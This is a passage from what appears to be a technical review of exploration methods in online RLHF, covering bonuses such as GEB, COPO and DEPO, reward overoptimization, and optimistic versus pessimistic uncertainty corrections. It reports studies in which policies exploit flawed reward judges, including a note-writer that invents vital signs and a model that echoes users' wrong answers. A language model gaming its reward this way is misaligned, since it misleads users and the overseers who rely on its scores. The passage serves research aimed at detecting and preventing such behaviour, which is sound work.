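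The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) is designed to meet this condition. It replaces the reward inside the maximum with one that also depends on π_ref, which offsets the pull of the KL penalty. Under reverse KL, the bonus then simplifies to the average of a function u over reference responses. The developer can choose any u that stays above 1 and meets a condition on its derivatives. Any u that depends only on π and decreases as π increases will do.

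| Method | u(x, y) under reverse KL |
| --- | --- |
| XPO and SELM | 1 − log π |
| VPO | 1 − (π_cal/π_ref) · log π |
| GEB, linear | 2 − π |
| GEB, reciprocal | 1/π |
| GEB, arctanh | 1 + arctanh(1 − π) |

In VPO's row, π_cal is the calibration distribution. Strictly, VPO meets the condition only with equality, because π_ref cancels out when the bonus is averaged over reference responses. All the methods in the table lower the probability of responses that some model has already produced, and they differ in how strongly they do so at different probabilities. GEB doesn't add any information about which untried responses might be good.

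The condition also uses rarity as a stand-in for uncertainty. In practice, Li and colleagues replace π_s with the reference model because they can't compute the mixture of all past policies. A kind of response that the reference model rarely gives then counts as unexplored, even if labelers judged a thousand examples of it in earlier rounds.

### What GEB achieved

Li and colleagues trained two models for three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, with a reward model as the simulated labeler. They measured how often the trained model beat its starting point on held-out prompts, and repeated this experiment five times. They also ran AlpacaEval 2 on the Llama model and a separate mathematics experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. These are the results under reverse KL:

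| Training method | Win rate, Mistral (5 runs) | Win rate, Llama (5 runs) | AlpacaEval 2, Llama | Mathematics, average Pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO without a bonus | 77.49 | 72.89 | 25.72 | 56.94 |
| GEB, linear | 80.60 | 73.90 | 28.27 | 61.87 |
| GEB, reciprocal | 79.69 | 74.36 | 26.10 | 62.75 |
| GEB, arctanh | 79.60 | 74.55 | 24.90 | 62.26 |

On held-out prompts, the gains are about one to three points, with standard deviations of around one point. Including runs with other distance measures, 13 of the 18 comparisons with DPO have p-values below 0.05. However, Li and colleagues tried several values of κ and kept the best result, while plain DPO has no such setting to tune. On AlpacaEval 2, the three GEB variants rank in the reverse order from the Llama model's held-out prompts, and one does worse than DPO.

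The older bonuses (XPO, SELM and VPO) beat plain DPO in only three of six single-run comparisons in this setup. XPO and VPO beat it on Mistral, and SELM beat it on Llama.

There is another reason to doubt that exploration explains the gains. GEB applies its bonus only to the rejected response in each pair, to avoid lowering the probability of answers the labeler preferred. But DPO already lowers the probability of rejected responses, so the bonus mostly strengthens that effect. When the bonus was applied to all responses, the Mistral model's win rates were between 79.6 and 79.8 in single runs, compared with 78.4 for DPO and 79.7 to 81.0 for the rejected-only version. Some of the gain remains when the bonus covers all responses, but a good part of it may come from penalizing rejected responses more heavily.

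The responses themselves changed little. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a body of text divided by the total number of such sequences. For two-word sequences, it was 0.2700 with DPO and between 0.2694 and 0.2738 with GEB. For four-word sequences, it was 0.8418 with DPO and at most 0.8448 with GEB. Li and colleagues found that GEB's policies sample more responses with a low probability under the reference model. This may reflect length rather than exploration, since longer texts also have lower probabilities and related bonuses have made responses longer. GPT-4 rated GEB's responses about as coherent as DPO's.

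The mathematics experiment is more convincing. Li and colleagues began with about 17,000 problems and removed the 5,000 or so that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. Correct answers to the remaining 12,000 are rare, so a bonus ought to help. A program checked the answers, so the policy couldn't benefit from a reward model's mistakes. Pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of sixteen attempts is correct, rose from 57.8 to between 64.6 and 65.8 on OlympiadBench. It rose by five to six points on AIME 2025, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain is fewer than two problems.

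Each training pair in this experiment consisted of one correct and one incorrect answer, so a problem could not contribute to training until sampling had produced a correct answer. The result therefore supports a bonus for answers that are rare but that sampling can still find. For much rarer answers, Li and colleagues' only evidence is a toy problem with 1,000 options. Over 5,000 rounds of 64 samples, DPO settled on an inferior option, while all three variants of GEB found the best one.

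### Which two responses to compare

The labeler compares an unusual response with a second response, and a poor choice of the second can make the label useless. Some methods choose pairs by how much several reward models disagree about them. XPO, SELM and VPO instead fix in advance where each response comes from. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how both of the usual choices of source can go wrong.

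VPO draws both responses from the current policy. Suppose there are three responses, A with a reward of 1 and B and C with rewards of 0, and VPO's calibration distribution mostly gives A. If no comparison has involved A yet, the rewards of B and C relative to A are highly uncertain, so optimism favors B and C. The policy then samples B and C, and the labeler compares them with each other, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty about their rewards relative to A. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, this continues for up to ½·exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the model can assign.

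XPO and SELM compare a response from the policy with one from the reference model. This fails when the reference model is poor. Suppose the reference model almost always gives a response worth 0, while two rare responses are worth 10 and 8. The better one loses to the usual response about once in 22,000 comparisons and the other about once in 3,000, so it would take thousands of labels to tell them apart. In a direct comparison, the better one would win 88% of the time, so a handful of labels would be enough. Li and Yan's formal result for this case is fairly weak, though, because it guarantees only a 1-in-64 chance of a shortfall of 0.01.

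The remedy is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and to measure optimism relative to the current policy as well. The policy used for comparison then improves along with the current one. The number of comparisons required no longer grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. But the guarantee is for a setting where every response is a separate option, and its bound grows with the square of the number of responses, so it can't be applied directly to text.

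*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion and tests it on language models. Its method, SE-POPO, draws the second response from a fixed opponent for a while, then replaces the opponent with the policy trained against it. The opponent has to be only slightly worse than the policy for labels to be informative, and each replacement improves the opponent by a roughly constant amount.

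They also apply the bonus to the predicted chance of beating the opponent instead of to the reward. A response that already wins 99% of the time has almost nothing more to gain from this bonus, whereas its reward could rise without limit. With these two changes, the number of comparisons needed grows with the seventh power of the reward range, assuming preferences are linear in known features. Xie and colleagues had called exponential growth in this number an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model.

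In a test with ordinary DPO, drawing both responses from the current policy gave a 91.2% win rate against the starting model by the third round, compared with 89.4% when one response came from the reference model. The full method scored 40.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. On held-out prompts from the training distribution, however, their win rates were almost equal, at 73.3%, 73.0% and 72.4% respectively.

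Chen and colleagues also noticed that XPO and SE-POPO write longer answers than DPO, by about 4% on AlpacaEval 2. They attribute this to the bonus. Both methods lower the probability of sampled responses relative to the reference model, and a policy can easily differ from that model by writing more.

### Bonuses that keep track of past comparisons

All the bonuses so far treat a response as unexplored if some model rarely gives it. A more direct approach is to record which responses labelers have already compared. A simple version from classical reinforcement learning gives each option a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried it. This fails for text because N would be zero for almost every long response.

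*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-Based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses random coin flips to estimate how often a response has appeared. Each time a response appears in the data, the method assigns it a new list of random numbers, each either +1 or −1. A small network learns to predict these lists from the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. Its best prediction is the average of the response's lists, which is the list itself if the response has appeared once and close to zero if it has appeared a hundred times. The mean square of an average of N coin flips is 1/N, so the size of the network's output gives an estimate of how often the response has appeared. Similar responses have similar representations, so they share a count. For example, two phrasings of the advice to practice tonight should get nearly the same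 count.

Their method, COPO, adds this count-based bonus to DPO. After three rounds on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.9, compared with 24.3 for SELM and 22.2 for online DPO. On Llama 3, the adjusted scores were 35.5 for COPO, 34.7 for SELM and 33.2 for online DPO. Without the adjustment, COPO scored lower than SELM on Llama 3, at 32.9 against 34.8. COPO also made answers longer as a side effect. In the last round on Zephyr, the average answer grew by 5% and the adjusted score slipped from its peak of 27.2. Bai and colleagues suspect that their bonus encourages longer sentences because the counting network rates these as new.

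Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep track of directions instead of counts. Their method, DEPO, represents each response by 512 numbers taken from a frozen language model, and each comparison by the difference ψ between its two responses. It accumulates past comparisons in a matrix V = λI + Σψψᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and λ a small constant, and assigns a new pair the uncertainty

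b = γ · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

Suppose λ = γ = 1, every ψ has length 1, and 99 past comparisons all differ in the same direction, perhaps from terse to detailed. Then b has fallen from 1 to 0.1 for another pair that differs in this direction, but it is still 1 for a pair that differs in a perpendicular direction, perhaps from formal to candid. So an improbable response can count as familiar under DEPO if labelers have already judged many like it.

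Zhang and colleagues compared four methods using the same base model and simulated labeler. POPO is the inner loop of SE-POPO. The coverage column shows how evenly the collected comparisons spread over the 512 directions (the maximum is 1). The last column comes from a separate experiment on programming problems of medium difficulty.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on held-out prompts | Coverage | Programs that pass all tests |
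| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 0.73 | 14.5% |
| XPO | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 0.75 | 15.2% |
| POPO | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 0.77 | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 74.1 ± 0.5 | 0.81 | 18.8% |

The coverage column measures what exploration is supposed to change, and it improves slightly. The programming results are useful because the labels came from running the code, as in GEB's mathematics experiment. On the programming tasks, XPO and POPO gained less than a point over DPO, while DEPO gained more than four.

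The uncertainty term seems unlikely to explain the gains. The loss that Zhang and colleagues use in practice adds this term, b, to β log(π/π_ref) inside a logistic function, with b scaled so that its median over past comparisons is about 0.02. Adding 0.02 changes the strength of the bonus's push on a typical pair by at most 2%, so b would make much difference only for pairs far less familiar than the median. The gains may well be real, but they could come from other parts of the procedure.

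The overall strength of the bonus clearly does matter. When Zhang and colleagues doubled its weight, DEPO's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts dropped from 92.8% to 89.6%, below the 91.2% that DPO reached with no bonus. COPO's final score on Llama 3 fell from 35.5 to 34.8 when Bai and colleagues raised the weight fivefold. GEB's results were stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth the size of the main loss, and got worse above that.

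## Does exploring rare responses make overoptimization worse?

Exploration makes overoptimization worse when the policy trains on unchecked scores for rare responses. If labelers judge those responses first, overoptimization becomes less likely, because their labels correct scores that the policy would otherwise learn to exploit.

### One overrated answer, three outcomes

Suppose the policy tells one panicking speaker in a thousand to have a couple of drinks before going on stage. The advice sounds warm and candid, and the reward model scores it one point above the usual answers. Labelers would score it two points below those answers.

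If the advice goes to a labeler, the reward model's mistake does little harm, because the developer usually needs only a few comparisons to correct it and no user receives the advice. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labelers choose the usual answer 88% of the time, while the reward model predicts 27%. Training on such comparisons changes the gap between the two answers' scores, on average, in proportion to the difference between these probabilities. The average change shrinks as the scores improve and reaches zero once the reward model also predicts 88%. About one label in eight will favor the drinks, so a single comparison may not correct the error.

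Now suppose nobody labels the advice and the policy trains on its score. If each update raises the odds of the advice by about 10%, the advice grows from 0.1% of answers to half of them in 69 updates. Exploration speeds this up. If an exploration bonus had already raised the advice to 2% of answers, reaching half would take only 39 updates.

For much rarer responses, exploration can determine whether the policy ever produces one that exposes the error. InstructGPT's policy sampled about 256,000 responses during reinforcement learning. In that many samples, a kind of response with a one-in-a-million probability has about a 23% chance of appearing at least once. If exploration makes it a hundred times more likely, it will appear about 26 times, and training can start to reinforce it.

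Only some scoring errors do this damage. Reinforcement learning typically raises a response's probability when its advantage, the difference between its score and the average for that prompt, is positive. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a score as unreliable when the estimated and true advantages have opposite signs. If the reward model had scored the drinks one point below the usual answers instead of two, it would still have been wrong, but training would have discouraged the advice.

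Finally, the labeler may make the same mistake as the reward model. A simulated labeler may have been trained on comparisons that included nothing like this advice, and a hurried person may favor the advice for its warm tone. The label then agrees with the mistaken score, and more labels from the same source make the reward model more confident in it.

### What decides the outcome

Whether labelers catch the error in time depends largely on how many labels arrive per policy update. Let p be the probability of the advice, and let g be the growth in the logarithm of its odds per update (0.1 in the example). Each update then raises p by about g·p(1 − p). If the developer labels N pairs of ordinary samples per update, each pair sets the advice against a different answer with probability 2p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) cancels, so by the time the probability has risen from p₀ to q, the expected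 number of useful comparisons is

2N(q − p₀)/g

With 64 labels per update, the first useful comparison should arrive before the advice doubles from its original 0.1% of answers. With one label per hundred updates, there is about a 1% chance that anyone has judged the advice by the time it reaches 5%.

Frequent labeling therefore offers some protection even under passive exploration, because an overrated answer has to become common before it does much harm, and labelers see common answers. It doesn't help with good answers that the reward model underrates, because training keeps them rare and labelers seldom see them.

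Deliberate exploration can change either the number of comparisons or p in this calculation. Choosing rare responses for labeling adds comparisons while p is still small, whereas making the policy's unlabeled training samples more varied raises p without adding comparisons.

The labelers' accuracy on these responses also matters. If they choose the better answer with probability a, then with enough labels the reward model will score that answer log(a/(1 − a)) points above the other. At a = 88%, that is the correct two points. At 50%, the scores end up equal, and at 30% the drinks still score 0.85 points higher, however many labels the developer buys. Accuracy just above 50% is enough in principle to rank the better answer higher, but it requires buying many more labels. A majority of three labels is right 96% of the time when a = 88%, whereas reaching 95% takes about 270 labels when a = 55%.

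The last factor is whether users get the exploring policy. If an exploration bonus worth 0.1 points stays in the objective with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, it multiplies the odds of the favored response at the optimum by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7. A developer can avoid this by exploring only while collecting labels. For example, Asghari and colleagues sample each token from the five most probable when generating responses for comparison, but evaluate a policy that always picks the most probable token.

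This separation can itself cause problems. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose accuracy on its training samples stayed high while its accuracy on the evaluation set fell from about 75% to 58.4%. The paper attributes the drop to the model having adapted to the way training sampled its answers, an adaptation that did not carry over to the standard decoding used for evaluation. The evaluation questions also differed from the training questions, so decoding may be only part of the reason.

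### Sending labels where training will go

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) run the closest experimental test of these outcomes. They start with a cheap automated judge and use a small number of better labels to repair it before training the policy. They vary which responses receive the better labels.

Their theory bounds the loss from training on the repaired judge instead of the true reward. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, the loss is at most

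C · Var(remaining error) / (2β)

The variance is taken over the distribution from which the developer draws responses to label. C is the largest factor by which any policy that training might produce makes a response more probable than it is under that distribution. If the advice about drinks makes up 0.1% of the labeled sample and training could raise it to 30% of answers, C is at least 300. Raising the advice's share of the labeled sample to 10% would lower the ratio for this advice to 3.

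To keep C small, they propose "envelope sampling". They first train a policy on the unrepaired judge, then draw responses from it, giving extra weight to the less probable ones. These responses are rare under the original model, but the method selects them because they are the kind that the flawed judge would make common, not for their rarity alone. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly traces overoptimization to errors among the highest-scoring responses, which the base model seldom produces.

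Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate how many labels envelope sampling saves when a model has one good response and K equally likely bad ones that the judge overrates. If the bad responses together have probability ε, finding them all takes on the order of (K/ε)·log K labels with ordinary sampling and K·log K with envelope sampling. No sampling method can improve on K·log K by more than a constant factor. The result assumes that each label corrects the judge only on the labeled response, so a judge that generalizes could need fewer labels.

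One experiment tests this on a language model that answers trivia questions after the user has endorsed a wrong answer. The model can give only the correct answer or the user's, and the judge rewards agreement with the user. Optimizing against the judge raises the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate is still above 33%, because 97% of those labels are for correct answers. After 256 labels on envelope draws, it is 2.1%. Labeling every answer at least once takes about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 ordinary draws.

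This is good evidence for the mechanism because the correct answers are known and the researchers compute the optimal policy exactly. But it's also an easy case because there are only two possible answers, so once the judge stops favoring the wrong one, the policy has no other wrong answer to shift toward.

Their second experiment uses real text. A 4-billion-parameter model writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a larger model scores the notes for completeness. This judge rewards notes that list vital signs, even invented ones. In one conversation, the doctor says only that the vital signs look normal. The note lists a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other invented measurements, and the judge gives it full marks.

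The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra assess eight notes, and another model rewrote the judge's instructions in light of those assessments. They then trained the note-writing model with DPO for 128 updates. The results average three runs:

| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge repaired with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
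| Judge repaired with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 19.8% figure runs from 4.7% to 42.2%. After 64 updates in one run, 13 of 64 notes had three or more invented vital signs with the ordinary repair, and none did with the envelope repair. When Dandapanthula and colleagues repeated the training twice with the same two repaired judges and new random seeds, the counts were 15 and 10 out of 128.

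Judging by the rewritten instructions from that run, labels on the worst cases may have helped by showing how serious the error was as well as revealing it. The instructions based on ordinary notes did include a rule against inventing vital signs. But they generally limited a section with a false claim to one point out of two and gave a missing section zero, so inventing values could still raise the score. The instructions based on envelope notes gave zero to any invented set of vital signs.

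### Rewarding improbable text without new labels

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested exploration with a reward model that receives no new labels. Entropy is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's responses, and it is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that the policy maximizes the average of

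r(x, y) − (c/|y|) · log π(y|x)

Here c is the strength of the bonus and |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Without the division by length, the policy could earn the bonus by writing longer responses.

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. They tried six values of c between 0.01 and 0.5. GPT-4o-mini judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

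| Model | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable |
| 2.8B | Overoptimized | Overoptimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Stable |
| 6.9B | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable |

The 1-billion-parameter model improved on its starting point at the lower learning rate, but it did about as well without the bonus (c = 0), so the bonus didn't cause the improvement. At 2.8 billion parameters, every strength of the bonus led to overoptimization, and none beat the starting model.

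With a KL penalty, the policy's divergence from the reference model grew quickly at first and then slowly. With an entropy bonus, it grew roughly linearly for the smallest and largest models without immediate collapse, while the middle model overoptimized severely at similar divergences. The policy's change from one update to the next stayed bounded under the KL penalty but kept growing under the entropy bonus. Çağatan and Akgün tried to stop this growth in the 2.8-billion-parameter model by tightening the limit on each update from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, but the changes kept growing and the model still overoptimized.

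Entropy rose in the runs that overoptimized and fell in the stable ones. The bonus may have caused the overoptimization by pushing policies toward improbable text that the reward model overrated. But the overoptimization may instead have raised entropy, if policies that were already exploiting the reward model drifted into improbable text. A high learning rate could also have caused both the overoptimization and the rise in entropy.

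Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign of the bonus so that it penalized entropy. The 1-billion-parameter model then trained stably at the higher learning rate with c = 0.05 or 0.1, and at 0.05 its win rate was competitive with the KL penalty's. Because this was an intervention, it is better evidence of causation than the correlation. But the entropy penalty did not work at 2.8 billion parameters, where weak penalties stalled learning and strong ones led to overoptimization. Each setting also had only one run.

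There is a further reason not to blame entropy alone, because the KL penalty contains an entropy bonus of its own:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · entropy(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)]

The last term rewards text that is probable under the reference model. Çağatan and Akgün used β = 0.05 and did not divide the KL penalty by length. Their strongest entropy bonus, c = 0.5, comes to about 0.017 for a 30-token summary. The stable KL runs therefore weighted entropy about three times as heavily as the runs with the strongest bonus, but they also had a term that kept the text close to the reference model's. The failed runs lacked that term. The study shows that an entropy bonus can't replace it, but doesn't show that adding exploration to an ordinary KL penalty makes overoptimization worse.

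Çağatan and Akgün also show that applying the entropy objective to a fixed set of comparisons, then adding length normalization and a target margin between preferred and rejected responses, gives an existing method called SimPO. SimPO often works well, plausibly because it trains only on labeled responses. Even so, it overoptimized in their 1-billion-parameter experiments at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and did much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. Labeling every training response doesn't prevent overoptimization if the policy moves far enough from those responses.

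### Other tests of exploration strength

Few experiments vary the strength of exploration against a learned reward model and measure the true reward separately. Most related work leaves out one of these elements.

Sampling temperature is the simplest way to control exploration, since a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. *T1* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks often collapsed within a few steps at temperatures of 1.0 or below. A temperature of 1.2 worked better, but much higher temperatures were harmful. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found training more stable at 1.2, while a low temperature reduced both the reward and the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. These results show that too little variety can damage training, but they provide little evidence about exploiting a learned reward model, because a program can usually check the answers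 to such reasoning tasks.

A bonus for variety can give a model something new to exploit, even when a program checks the answers. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) points out that on hard problems a model can earn a diversity bonus much more easily than a reward for a correct answer. Its method therefore caps the bonus and gives it only for correct answers. A developer who wants tactful answers has no equivalent check, and would have to use the reward model to determine which unusual answers deserve the bonus.

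Best-of-n sampling is another partial test, because drawing more responses turns up rarer ones and researchers can measure how the true reward changes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treated a gold reward model's scores as the true reward and found that overoptimization was worse when the smaller reward model had less data or noisier labels. Drawing more samples didn't always keep making things worse, though. In some cases, the true reward fell or stayed flat as the number of samples grew, then rose suddenly at larger numbers.

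However, increasing n strengthens selection as well as exploration. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) separates the two in a simplified mathematical model by keeping the number of samples fixed and varying how strongly the choice among them favors high scores. An intermediate strength works best, because very weak selection makes little use of the reward model's information and very strong selection magnifies its errors. The same set of rare candidates can therefore help or hurt, depending on how strongly the developer favors high scores.

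Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that too little exploration can make overoptimization worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, then continued training against three learned reward models while measuring accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems. Their measure of accumulated damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. They attribute the increase to low entropy in the more cautious, higher-β policies.

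The evidence for that explanation is weak. The three policies had almost the same entropy before the second stage, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most cautious one gained entropy during it. The strength of the second-stage penalty also depended on β, so the policies differed in more than their starting points. The damage measure also leaves out most of the training, because it excludes every moment when the true reward is ahead of the learned reward, relative to their starting values.

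### When the labeler also scores the result

Many exploration studies could not detect the third outcome, in which the labeler shares the error, even if it happened. They use one simulated labeler both to supply the preferences and to score the final policy. Write the labeler's score for a response as t + e, where t is the true reward and e is the labeler's error. The measured improvement is then

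(gain in t) + (gain in e)

Training on this labeler's preferences favors responses with a high t + e, whether the high part is t or e. A method that explores better will find more responses of both kinds, so it can outperform other methods by finding more of the labeler's mistakes.

Such an evaluation can still reveal some overoptimization. If the policy exploits an error in the small reward model it trains on, and the labeler doesn't share that error, the labeler's scores will fall. Asghari and colleagues saw earlier online methods improve and then deteriorate, as judged by the labeler. The evaluation can't reveal whether a policy has learned to exploit the labeler itself.

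| Study | Source of the labels or reward | How the researchers scored the final policy | Independent check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same reward model | None beyond individual examples |
| Li and colleagues, chat | 8-billion-parameter reward model | Apparently the same model on held-out prompts | GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2; answer key on MATH-500 |
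| Çağatan and Akgün | Fixed reward model | GPT-4o-mini | The judge is a separate model |
| Dandapanthula and colleagues, clinical notes | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra | None |
| Dandapanthula and colleagues, trivia | Answer key | Answer key | The answers are known |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Three learned reward models | Answer key | The answers are known |

People did not judge the final policies in any of these studies. Asghari and colleagues used a labeler that was trained on real human feedback and was much larger than the policy, which probably makes it harder to exploit. But the labeler's training data may not have included the unusual responses that their method seeks out, and their evaluation can't measure how accurately it labels them.

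A second language model is a useful but only partly independent check. If both models favor long or confident answers, both will highly rate a policy that learns to write them. This is a particular concern for exploration bonuses, since XPO and some of its successors lengthened answers.

Scoring responses against an answer key avoids this problem, but it covers only part of what people want from a response. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the versions of GEB that Li and colleagues tested with the usual KL penalty scored between 68.4% and 71.0%, compared with 67.6% for DPO. Those policies had trained on general chat preferences, so the scores suggest that exploration didn't damage their mathematics. The scores don't measure whether the policies' advice to a nervous speaker improved. On chat, the two judges ranked the versions of GEB in opposite orders.

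## Should uncertainty raise or lower a response's reward?

When a reward model's estimate for a rare response is uncertain, a developer can raise the response's reward so that labelers see it (optimism) or lower it so that the policy doesn't learn a mistake (pessimism). Both methods address epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels would remove. More labels wouldn't remove disagreement among labelers. If people split evenly over two answers, additional labels would only measure the split more precisely.

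### One formula with two signs

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both corrections from the KL-penalized objective. They replace the reward model's single score with a probability distribution over the true reward, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and then ask which single number should represent that distribution during training.

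If the reward r is known, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). If it is uncertain, one option is to average this factor over the possible rewards, which is equivalent to training on

r_opt = β log E[exp(r/β)]

For a normal distribution, E[exp(r/β)] = exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

r_opt = μ + σ²/(2β)

The correction is upward because the exponential curves upward. A reward one point above μ adds more to the average than a reward one point below μ takes away.

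Pessimism comes from imagining an adversary who chooses the reward distribution to make the expected reward low, but pays β times the KL divergence from the original distribution. In the normal case, the adversary's best choice is to shift the mean down by σ²/β, at a cost of σ²/(2β). The net result is

r_pess = −β log E[exp(−r/β)] = μ − σ²/(2β)

Maximizing the expected reward would neither raise nor lower a response's reward for uncertainty. The objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the uncertainty leaves μ and removes σ. If μ were the best possible estimate given all the evidence, a developer who cared only about the average outcome would ignore σ.

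Pessimism is useful largely because μ is not such an estimate. A reward model fitted to labels doesn't discount high scores enough when they rest on little data, and training the policy then selects the responses whose scores are most overestimated. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty is a rough substitute for the missing discount. Optimism is useful for a separate reason: labels on uncertain responses improve later policies, a benefit that the objective for a single round of training doesn't include.

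### A worked example

Suppose β = 0.1 and a prompt has three possible responses. The common one has a known reward of 0.5, and the reference model gives it 98% of the time. The reference model gives each of the two rare ones 1% of the time, and the reward model estimates a reward of 0.6 for each, with σ = 0.2. The correction for each rare response is 0.2²/(2 × 0.1) = 0.2.

| Rule | Reward used for each rare response | Probability of each rare response | Probability of the common response |
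| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimism | 0.8 | 14.5% | 70.9% |
| Mean | 0.6 | 2.6% | 94.7% |
| Pessimism | 0.4 | 0.4% | 99.3% |

Now suppose labels show that the rare responses have true rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. The optimal policy then gives the good one about 36% of the time and almost never gives the bad one, and the average true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.64.

Before labeling, all three policies in the table earn the same average true reward, 0.5, because the good and bad rare responses cancel out, so the benefit of optimism comes entirely from the labels. If labelers compare pairs of samples from the policy, the good response is paired with a different one in about 25 of every 100 pairs under optimism, 5 under the mean and 0.7 under pessimism. Labelers would prefer it to the common response only 60% of the time, so measuring its lead to within about 0.1 takes roughly 400 such comparisons.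 Getting that many requires labeling about 1,600 pairs under optimism and 54,000 under pessimism.

Optimism is also the riskier choice for a policy that people use. If both rare responses had a true reward of 0.1, the optimistic policy would average 0.38, while the pessimistic one would stay just below 0.5.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

An ordinary reward model gives a score without a σ. The most common remedy is an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random seeds, whose scores serve as samples from the distribution. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining the scores. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from the pessimistic formula:

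| Rule | Reward used in training | When the formula gives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Average score | β → ∞ |
| Worst case | Lowest score | β → 0 |
| Variance penalty | Average − λ · variance | Normal distribution, with λ = 1/(2β) |

When β is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution keeps the adversary from altering it, so the result is the average score. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears, and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score.

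The variance penalty can be too large when the scores aren't normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and two score it at 0. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.16, but subtracting the variance penalty gives −0.09, below every model's score. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71% for five models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default, because small ensembles estimate finer features of the distribution even less accurately.

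Coste and colleagues tuned λ and found that 0.5 worked best for best-of-n sampling. For their reinforcement learning runs with β = 0.01, the formula would give λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning λ may compensate for variances that don't match the real uncertainty, and allow the adversary's β to differ from that of the KL penalty. Their paper is a derivation without training experiments, so it provides no evidence that the formula's λ works better than a tuned one.

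The reward models in an ensemble also need a common zero point. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so models that agree about every comparison can still give the same response different scores, which inflates the ensemble's variance. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

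A Bayesian head estimates σ with less compute. The reward model's last layer computes the score as θᵀz, where z is the network's representation of the prompt and response. The method treats only the weights θ as uncertain, which gives the score an approximately normal distribution with variance zᵀH⁻¹z. The matrix H has the same role as V in DEPO's exploration bonus, so the variance is large in directions that past comparisons rarely covered.

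### Exploring with one policy and releasing another

One way to reconcile the two signs is to be optimistic when choosing comparisons and pessimistic when training the policy that people will use. The two rules conflict only while σ is large. In the worked example, suppose the good response has an estimated reward of 0.9 and σ = 0.05 after labeling. The correction then shrinks from 0.2 to 0.0125, and even the pessimistic policy gives that response about 33% of the time.

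Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze a formal version of this split, assuming that rewards are linear in known features. They begin with a fixed set of comparisons. Let r* be the true reward, r̂ the learned reward, π̂ the policy trained on it and π any competing policy. The amount by which π̂ falls short of π is at most

E_π[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*]

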